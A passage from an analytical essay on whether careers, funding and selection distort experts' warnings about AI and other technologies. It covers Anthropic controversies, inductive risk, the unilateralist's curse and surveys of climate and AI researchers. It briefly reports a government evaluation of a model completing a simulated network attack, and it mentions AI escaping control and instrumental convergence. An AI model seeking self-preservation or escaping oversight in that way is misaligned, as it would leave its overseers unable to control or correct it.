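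Outsiders could test the claim about capability, unlike most claims about motives. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes giving the model a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

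So Anthropic had not made up the model's capabilities. The danger was less certain, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In May, OpenAI offered a model of roughly equal skill only to vetted cyber defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This suggests that Anthropic was not alone in its concern, though OpenAI might also have restricted its model because it thought restrictions made good publicity.

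### Rules that shut out rivals

A company might also exaggerate danger to get rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Suppose a new law requires safety tests that cost every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks was responding to an essay shared by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who described himself in it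 as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the accusation, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

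Sacks's theory explains why a company might welcome rules that slow its own work. It best fits rules that cost every developer about the same, and it poorly fits rules that exempt small developers, since those burden only the large companies. The exemptions Anthropic has supported or opposed would therefore be a better test of the theory than the tone of Clark's essay.

The accusation returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Dozens of members of Congress called for action. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op" for which somebody had long been preparing. Musk and Sacks have interests too, since Musk owns a company that competes with Anthropic and venture capitalists such as Sacks make money from start-ups. Anyone who dismisses Clark's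 fears because of his job should also discount their accusations, though their interests do not make them wrong.

### What safety donors pay for

Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who saw Coxon's post as the start of a well-funded publicity campaign. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had spread the post within minutes. He traced many of them to overlapping funding networks, including Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds. Both men are investors in Anthropic.

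The rapid sharing of a post about extinction is poor evidence of coordination, because people who already fear extinction would share it quickly anyway. Funding is a more serious concern. A researcher whose salary comes from a donor worried about AI may find it awkward to conclude that there is little to worry about, and her standing among colleagues may suffer if she does. But many people who work on AI safety have skills that other employers would pay for, so a calmer conclusion need not leave them without an income.

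Donors can also make a field sound more alarmed without influencing anyone's opinion. Suppose ten researchers honestly put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 40%, an average of 9.6%. A donor who wants to prevent the catastrophe will naturally fund people who take it seriously. If he funds the four most worried, his grantees' average is 20%. This selection effect would make funded experts a misleading sample of expert opinion, even though their warnings would be sincere.

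Thayer's suspicion about the donors' Anthropic shares is harder to support. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose chair, Max Tegmark, signed a public attack on Anthropic the day before its shares began trading. This makes it seem unlikely that Tallinn's giving was meant to raise the value of his investment.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on Anthropic, and published it on 18 November 2026. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns that "recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control" but is racing to build it first. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then does the same. The signatories also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, while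 weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The next day's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in a share sale.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, sets out the center's more detailed charges. The center says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause development regardless of what other companies do. It also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks alleged a year earlier.

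The statement is good evidence that many informed people think Anthropic profits from its warnings, but it includes no claim that the warnings are exaggerated. The Center for AI Safety also organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders signed. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Those researchers evidently believe the warnings and object to what Anthropic does about them. Other signatories, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, have little in common with those researchers.

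Anthropic says it is creating a "race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If that is the plan, a reputation for safety has to be worth money, so profiting from it does not prove bad faith. The reputation also has some basis. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index ranked Anthropic first among nine companies, though with only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

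Dropping the promise to pause is more awkward for Anthropic, because a pause would have cost it money. A sincere company might still drop the promise on the grounds that pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead, but a cynical company would give the same reason.

Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argues that this warning means more than the company's earlier ones, because a prospectus carries legal liability. But investors are more likely to sue over a risk a company left out than over one it overstated, so Anthropic's lawyers had reason to include the warning whatever its managers believed.

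### Predictions that could fail

Incentives could distort both warnings and reassurances about AI. Safety researchers might exaggerate the danger to protect their jobs, and AI developers might play it down to protect their profits and reputations. The same arguments can be made about climate change or nuclear war. A theory that can explain any statement is no evidence of whether a particular warning is sincere, so it needs to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

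If experts exaggerate danger in public, they should give lower estimates of it when they answer anonymously. If companies use warnings as advertising, they should talk more freely about extinction than about faults that would hurt their own customers.

If careers and funding reward alarm, people who give up those rewards should also become calmer. Coxon gave up his job and became harsher about his former employer, which counts against a purely financial explanation, at least in his case. But resigning also made him briefly famous, and people who resign over safety are likely to be the most worried to begin with.

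If this view is right, warnings should also become rarer when the penalties for them outweigh the rewards. In October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety had drawn criticism from influential politicians and might lead to investigations, lost government contracts or worse treatment in visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It was already in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. In June, export controls barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI released a comparable model (Axios, 2026, *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*). The reason for the difference was unclear, so nobody can say how much of this trouble Anthropic's warnings caused. The company told investors that it expected to keep speaking out about AI policy.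 If it does so while the penalties grow, that will be evidence against the idea that it warns for profit, unless the warnings attract more customers and recruits than they drive away.

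## The view that public caution is sincere, and how to test the three views

Most experts who give no public warning may sincerely think none is justified. They may have looked at the case for danger and found it weak, or they may think it could be right but lacks the evidence they would demand for any other claim. If so, they would say much the same thing anonymously, and more job security would not lead them to give warnings.

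Experts have good reason to distrust predictions of disaster from a new technology. Such predictions often rest on a chain of reasoning about something that does not exist yet, and scientists know that plausible reasoning often fails when tested. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is about one in three. A researcher who ignores such an argument may not be hiding a fear, and may never have estimated the probability of disaster before answering a survey.

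Radiation experts' risk ratings give some support to this view. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most of these experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but rate medical X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, as riskier. Experts who only wanted to protect their field would have little reason to worry people about X-rays, which some of them presumably use for a living. Their concern about radon is weaker evidence, because public worry about radon does not harm the nuclear industry.

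Sincere doubt may still be poorly informed. The AI experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, as Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

An expert can also have good reason to warn of a disaster she thinks is unlikely, if failing to warn of a real one would be far worse than a false alarm. She and her critics might therefore agree about the probability and disagree only about how much evidence a warning needs.

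### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence alone cannot settle that disagreement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Somebody checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should want to be much surer than somebody checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

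The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows how the problem arises in research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists use a statistical significance test to decide whether animals given a chemical have more cancer than untreated animals. A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Only a better experiment can reduce both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

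In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. They had given dioxin to groups of 50 female rats, and those on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than rats given none. If that dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would contain half an extra case on average, which no one could tell apart from chance. A toxicologist who reported no significant effect would be telling the truth, but a chemical that gave cancer to one person in a hundred would be a public health disaster.

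Scientists also make such judgements at the microscope. Three sets of experts examined the same slides of the rats' livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Dow's toxicologists reported the first count, a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency made the second, and seven pathologists made the third in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The seven disagreed about how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote. Their count lowered the estimate of the risk, so Maine relaxed its regulation. A pathologist can honestly classify doubtful growths either way, though calling them all harmless will probably miss some cancers and calling them all malignant will probably raise some false alarms.

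Some philosophers reply that scientists should report how likely a hypothesis is and leave the ethics to whoever uses the result. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so has decided that the evidence for that figure is good enough. His answer seems hasty, since an unsure scientist can give a range, and a slightly wrong probability usually does less harm than a wrong yes or no.

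Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics had a point but argues that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, when Fermi described a 10% chance to Rabi as "remote", he implied that nobody needed to act yet. Douglas adds that officials never see many of the choices scientists make during research, so they cannot correct for those choices.

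This concedes a good deal to the view that careers and funding silence experts. A scientist who demands overwhelming evidence before he warns anybody is giving false alarms a lot of weight relative to missed warnings, perhaps without noticing. He may have learned that standard in a profession that penalises false alarms more than missed warnings. Unlike the adviser in Morris's model, he isn't knowingly hiding anything, and he would say the same thing anonymously. But the profession's incentives have still kept a warning from the public, by shaping years earlier how much evidence he thinks a warning needs.

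But scientists also demand strong evidence for claims that alarm nobody, such as the discovery of a new particle, so a high standard need not come from fear of controversy. Demanding more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one is more suspicious.

Inductive risk does not excuse exaggeration. As Hempel pointed out, how bad an outcome would be does not affect whether it will happen. A scientist may reasonably warn the public about a 10% risk because the harm would be terrible, but that does not justify calling it a 60% risk.

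### The certainty trough

Researchers may also sound cautious because they know the weaknesses of their own results. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and defence officials for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. He found that the people who estimated the missiles' accuracy tended to be less sure of the figures than the people who relied on them. Opponents of the missile programme were less sure still. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line dips for the users, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

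The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe made a similar point in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on models. If researchers in other fields feel the same way, scientists may hedge when they advise a government, while executives speak confidently, because the two groups differ in what they know rather than because anyone is under pressure to keep quiet.

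However, uncertainty can be a reason for more concern as well as less. A modeller who doubts a forecast of 3 °C of warming should take 4 °C more seriously as well as 2 °C. Researchers who doubt their own results should also worry more than users do about a technology that is dangerous if it fails, such as a nuclear reactor. The same doubts may make them worry less about a technology that is dangerous if it works too well, such as Drexler's self-copying assemblers. The certainty trough therefore explains calm about powerful future machines better than it explains calm about faulty existing ones.

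A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), criticises the graph for treating political opposition as if it were distance from the research. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, said that nobody had rigorously tested the missiles, but he also wanted the United States to spend more on bombers. His doubts may have come more from his politics than from his distance from the test range. This criticism affects the opponents' end of the graph more than the difference between researchers and users, which matters more for expert caution.

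### Who enters a field and who speaks

Nuclear experts may see little danger in nuclear power because they know more about it, or they may have formed that view first and chosen the field partly because of it. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out the second possibility in a report on risk research. He also noted that among the general public, differences in knowledge explained very little of the variation in perceived risk.

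Selection can make a field both excited about a technology and relaxed about its dangers. Suppose 100 equally well-informed graduates are deciding whether to work on a new technology. Half expect it to arrive soon and half expect a long wait, and each half divides equally between people who expect it to do good and people who expect it to do harm. Most people would rather build something they think is both near and beneficial, so their choices might look like this:

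| What the graduates expect | Number of graduates | Number who join the field |
|---|---|---|
| Soon and beneficial | 25 | 15 |
| Soon and harmful | 25 | 5 |
| Late and beneficial | 25 | 4 |
| Late and harmful | 25 | 1 |

Of the 25 who join, 20 (80%) expect the technology soon and only 6 (24%) expect harm, compared with 50% of all the graduates in each case. Everyone is candid, and those who join know nothing that the others don't.

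AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, applied this reasoning to timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its page *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* argued that researchers who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers will expect it sooner than other AI researchers do, even if everyone is reasonable. Another page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, estimated that such effects had made predictions on the order of decades too early. That estimate is old, and AI has since advanced very quickly.

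Even when selection explains why a group shares an opinion, the opinion may be correct. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that the heads of AI companies are obviously bullish and have a reason to hype their work, but that they also see the most of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

AI also attracts people who expect it to do harm and want to prevent that. A company's safety team may therefore be more alarmed than its product team because of who chose to join each. Scientists in different disciplines can disagree in a similar way. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, a survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than physical scientists did. This may be because of who becomes a biologist, or because biologists know more about what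 radiation does to living things.

Selection also affects who speaks. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will leave it out. A reader who collects the predictions will find only early ones, although half the writers expected AI later.

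The same thing can happen with warnings, because a researcher who sees no danger seldom writes an essay to say so. Public statements can then express more alarm than anonymous survey answers from the same field, even if nobody exaggerates. To find out whether experts change what they say in public, researchers have to compare the same people's public and private answers, or randomly assign similar people to answer in public or in private.

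### Silence for the public good

Some experts believe a danger is real but keep quiet because they think speaking would make it worse. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, like Szilard, realised that a chain reaction in uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

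A warning about timelines can be dangerous in a similar way. A researcher who announces that AI will soon be very powerful may encourage companies and governments to race to build it. If she explains her reasons, she may also have to name the methods she expects to work.

Bostrom and colleagues give a more general reason to hesitate, which they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning scientists have made the same dangerous discovery, and each will publish it if they think that would do more good than harm. They are all somewhat mistaken about this, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The discovery becomes public if even one is too optimistic, so the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone.

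In their model, V is the true value of publishing, and each scientist's estimate is V plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that the error is less than x. If V is negative, the probability that at least one of N scientists mistakenly publishes is

1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is about 0.84. A single scientist would then publish by mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one does so is 58% with five scientists and 82% with ten, even though none of them is selfish or reckless.

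Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. A scientist might therefore think that speaking would do some good and still be right to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest holding a vote or, if that is impossible, imagining one and following the likely majority.

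An imaginary vote is only as accurate as people's beliefs about their peers. Under pluralistic ignorance, researchers would all imagine losing the vote even if most of them wanted to warn the public. The curse also applies less well to warnings than to leaks, because one person can reveal how to make a weapon, but a lone expert who warns of a danger may persuade nobody.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history gives some reason to doubt that conformity is best. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, argues that dissenters already risk losing funding and promotion, so a general rule of deference would make a bad problem worse. One reader of the essay added that the model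 assumes everybody is acting for the common good. Many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

It is often hard for an observer to tell whether an expert is staying silent to protect the public or out of self-interest, and the expert may not be sure either. Someone whose job depends on keeping quiet will find it convenient to believe that speaking would do harm. An AI company that keeps its methods secret may be protecting the public, but it is also protecting itself from competitors.

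Experts' behaviour can give some clues about their motives. An expert who keeps quiet for the public's sake should be willing to warn officials in confidence, even if they control her funding. She should also stay quiet after she retires if the information is still dangerous. Szilard's insistence on secrecy put his position at Columbia at risk, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it.

### Four tests

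The three views make different predictions about how experts behave when the pressures on them change, and about how their public forecasts turn out.

| Test | Careers and funding silence experts | Careers and funding reward alarm | Public caution is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers compared with named ones | More alarmed | Calmer | About the same |
| Statements after leaving or retiring | More alarmed | Calmer | Little change |
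| Past forecasting errors | Harm came sooner or was worse than forecast | Harm came later or was milder than forecast | No consistent direction, unless experts demand more evidence for alarming claims |
| Effect of protecting speakers | More warnings | Little change | Little change |

When experts' forecasts repeatedly prove too mild, the experts may have been afraid to speak, or they may have sincerely demanded more evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones. They may also have made an honest mistake, as Joliot's team did about the atomic bomb.

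Protecting people who give warnings does little to distinguish sincere caution from exaggeration. A law against firing them removes a penalty for speaking but leaves the rewards for raising alarm in place.

Experts who keep quiet for the public's sake may seem silenced in an anonymous survey, where they admit to more alarm than they express publicly. After they retire, they may seem sincere because they still say nothing. Experts whose careers have shaped their standards of proof are even harder to detect. They would give the same answers anonymously, after retirement and under legal protection, so only their past forecasts could reveal their careers' influence.

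## Surveys of what experts think and what they say

Comparing experts' anonymous answers with the ones they give by name is the most direct way to find out whether incentives change what they say. Pollsters have often asked climate scientists and AI researchers how bad things might get, but most of these polls record only anonymous answers, so they don't provide the named answers needed for the comparison.

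### Four ways to measure a private–public gap

The simplest method is to ask the same experts the same question twice, once anonymously and once for publication under their names. However, someone who has just admitted to a fear in private may feel obliged to repeat it publicly to stay consistent. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning each expert to answer either anonymously or by name. If 40% of the anonymous group and 25% of the named group say that a technology could cause a catastrophe, the difference of 15 percentage points is probably due to answering by name, since the groups were chosen at random. Researchers would also have to count refusals, because the most frightened experts may drop out when they learn that their names will appear.

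A list experiment hides each person's answer even from the researchers. Some experts see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Others see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My field plays down its dangers". If people with the short list agree with 2.1 statements on average and those with the long list with 2.5, about 40% of the experts agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can compare this figure with the share who will say the same thing under their own names.

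The protection costs a good deal of precision. If the number of statements that people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error with n people in each group is

1.96 × √(2/n)

With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points in either direction. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,000 people in each group, and surveys of experts are rarely that large.

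Another method is to ask experts what they think and then what they believe their peers think. If many researchers hide a fear, their colleagues should underestimate how common it is. But people also misjudge their peers for other reasons, such as listening too much to a few outspoken colleagues. And experts who say nothing publicly may still judge their peers correctly if they speak frankly to each other in private.

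Finally, researchers can ask experts whether they have ever kept quiet, and why. This is the only way to ask about motives directly, but it relies on experts to remember and report them honestly. For example, an expert may find it more comfortable to say they feared for their job than to admit they weren't sure they were right.

None of the surveys described below used a list experiment or compared named with anonymous answers. Two asked about peers' beliefs, two asked employees about speaking up or keeping quiet, and the rest collected anonymous opinions. A difference between those anonymous opinions and the public record does not by itself show that experts are holding back. Most researchers never appear in the newspapers on any subject, so if a third of a field anonymously reports fearing a catastrophe and only a dozen of its members have said so in the newspapers, it may be that nobody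 asked the others.

### What climate scientists expect

Wynes and colleagues invited the people who wrote IPCC reports from 2018 to 2023 to take a survey, and about 23% did. Their median forecast of peak warming by 2100 was 2.7 °C, which matches what modellers expect under governments' existing policies. About 86% of respondents expected warming of more than 2 °C, the level governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to stay well below, and 58% thought there was at least an even chance of reaching 3 °C.

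Two earlier polls had similar results. In a 2021 poll by the journal *Nature*, 60% of authors from the IPCC's physical science group thought warming of 3 °C or more was likely by 2100. In a 2024 poll by *The Guardian*, 77% of IPCC authors and editors expected at least 2.5 °C.

In its reports, the IPCC describes a range of scenarios, from rapid cuts in emissions to a world more than 4 °C warmer, but does not say how probable each one is. It does indicate that the scenarios with the highest emissions have become implausible. As Wynes and colleagues explain, this policy fits a concern that probabilities would make the future look more certain than it is. Emissions depend on elections, treaties and inventions, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. But engineers and planners need to know which future to prepare for, and without probabilities politicians have to choose the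 scenarios themselves.

The gap between what IPCC authors believe and what the IPCC publishes is poor evidence that anyone is suppressing a warning, because the IPCC withholds probabilities for the mild scenarios as well as the severe ones. Its authors are also free to give their own opinions, and some discuss in interviews whether the world can still meet its temperature targets.

The authors' guesses about their peers are more useful. As a group, they slightly overestimated each other's optimism about when the world will stop adding carbon dioxide to the air and about how much of it people will be removing each year by 2050. For removal, their median forecast was 5 billion tonnes, and their median guess about peers was 6 billion. The medians were identical for peak warming and for the chance of reaching 3 °C. These two questions are the most alarming of the four, so the error should have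 appeared there if climate scientists were hiding their worst fears from each other, though they could still be hiding them from the public.

Individual authors were much less accurate than the group at guessing their peers' views. Every correlation between their own forecasts and their guesses about peers was well above 0.31, the average in a review of 115 studies of the false-consensus effect. Authors with extreme views in either direction therefore tended to think their views were close to the average.

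Some answers are hard to reconcile. The median author expected the world to reach net zero emissions around 2075, which generally keeps warming below 2 °C in the IPCC's scenarios, yet most of the same authors expected more warming than that. They may distrust the scenarios, or some may have misunderstood a question. Wynes and colleagues could not tell which. If the question about net zero confused people, the small error in their guesses about their peers means even less.

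Respondents' answers also varied somewhat by speciality. Those who study the effects of climate change gave a median 60% chance of warming reaching 3 °C, while those who study how to limit it gave 40%. The groups did not differ significantly on the other three questions. Studying floods and crop failures may make bad outcomes easier to imagine, or more pessimistic people may choose to study such subjects.

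### What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the best survey of this kind in AI, conducted in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, to within a band of 20 percentage points. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible.

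The NLP researchers surveyed were divided on AGI and predicted a similar split among their colleagues. About 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards it. 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

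The misjudgements that Michael and colleagues emphasise concern other subjects:

| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
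| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |

In the survey by Michael and colleagues, two thirds of respondents doubted the value of most work in their own field, but on average they thought only about half of their colleagues did. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, and the researchers suggest that critics may be reluctant to speak up. Respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many colleagues thought private firms had too much influence.

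Researchers also seemed to underestimate their colleagues' optimism about the effects of their work. Some 87% expected NLP research to do more good than harm in future, but the average guess was again more than 15 points too low. Michael and colleagues think pessimists may have been over-represented in public discussion. The view that experts are silenced explains why researchers seemed to underestimate dissatisfaction with the field, and the view that experts benefit from raising alarm explains why they seemed to underestimate optimism, but neither view explains both.

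Guessing would also explain both. People who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. Every error in the table is in that direction, and Michael and colleagues mention this possibility. It weakens the reassuring result on AGI, because opinion there was split nearly in half and even blind guesses would have seemed well informed.

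Even anonymous answers may not be entirely sincere. Michael and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered to show which camp they belonged to. Some respondents also said they would have agreed with the statement about catastrophe if it had not mentioned all-out nuclear war, so the 36% may leave out people who were seriously worried about something smaller. But "plausible" is a weak word, so a researcher could have agreed while putting the chance at 1%.

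### Extinction as a probability and as a worry

The most quoted figures on AI risk come from AI Impacts, which has asked machine learning researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The median answer in its 2022 survey was 5%, according to Fortune (2026), but it was 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI in general. The change of wording apparently doubled the answer, so the 5% is best treated as a rough figure.

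A larger survey seems to show much less concern about existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% wrote something that the team classed as existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Karanam, a member of the team, wrote about the survey under the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

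The two results are compatible. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about misinformation, the median probability would be 5% and the share naming extinction as their top worry would be zero. Karanam's title claims more than the answers support, because a person can be concerned about more than one thing.

It is still odd that people who see a 5% chance of extinction would worry more about fake news. Some of them may not take their own estimate very seriously, perhaps because they had never thought about the question before AI Impacts asked it. But people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. They worry about what is already happening or what they could do something about. Some of those who wrote "misuse" may also have meant something as grave as an engineered plague.

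The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It used 51 categories, so none could be very large. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). An answer could belong to up to three categories. If no answer belonged to more than one of these five, they would add up to 12%, which is more than malicious use. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 4%, so in either case most researchers named something else.

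O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and for a framing that hides uncertainty and disagreement. They also point out its focus on existential risk. They are right that knowing how to build AI does not make anyone a good forecaster. The charge of hiding disagreement is weaker. According to Field, roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, so the answers were spread widely around the median. The open question also has a framing, because it limits people to one worry.

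The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also provides a rough test of whether companies silence their researchers. If they do, company researchers should seem more frightened than academics when they answer anonymously. Instead, company researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They also worried more than academics about hype and jobs, and less about the environment. The test is weak because it groups all kinds of firms together, and because frightened researchers may already have left for universities. But it gives no sign of a large hidden fear among company staff in 2024.

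### Sincere doubt and unfamiliar ideas

Field surveyed 111 AI experts on their opinions and their knowledge of AI safety research, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the risk of catastrophe from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), agreement averaged 3.6 among industry staff, 3.3 among academics and 1.6 among safety researchers. The survey collected no personal information, so industry staff could have admitted to fears they could not express at work. They were instead the most dismissive group, though there were only about 18 of them.

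The link between low concern and unfamiliarity with safety research was weak. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to preserve itself and gain control of resources. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that the risk of catastrophe is overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

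Even that small correlation may not mean that ignorance causes doubt. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. They knew the terms and rejected the statement, so they could account for much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary.

Field tested the effect of information more directly by randomly giving each respondent one of four passages to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. A short passage may be too little to change an expert's mind, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey. Still, the result does not suggest that explaining the argument to sceptics would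 persuade them.

Although 43% of experts thought the risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least one in five must therefore have agreed with both statements, and these experts can't be classed simply as worried or unworried. Their position is reasonable, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. A journalist who had only one of the two answers could describe the same researcher as a sceptic or as a worrier, depending on which answer it was.

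### A panel of specialists in risk

Some of the highest estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues. The panel of 272 experts from 37 countries went through three rounds between September and November 2025.

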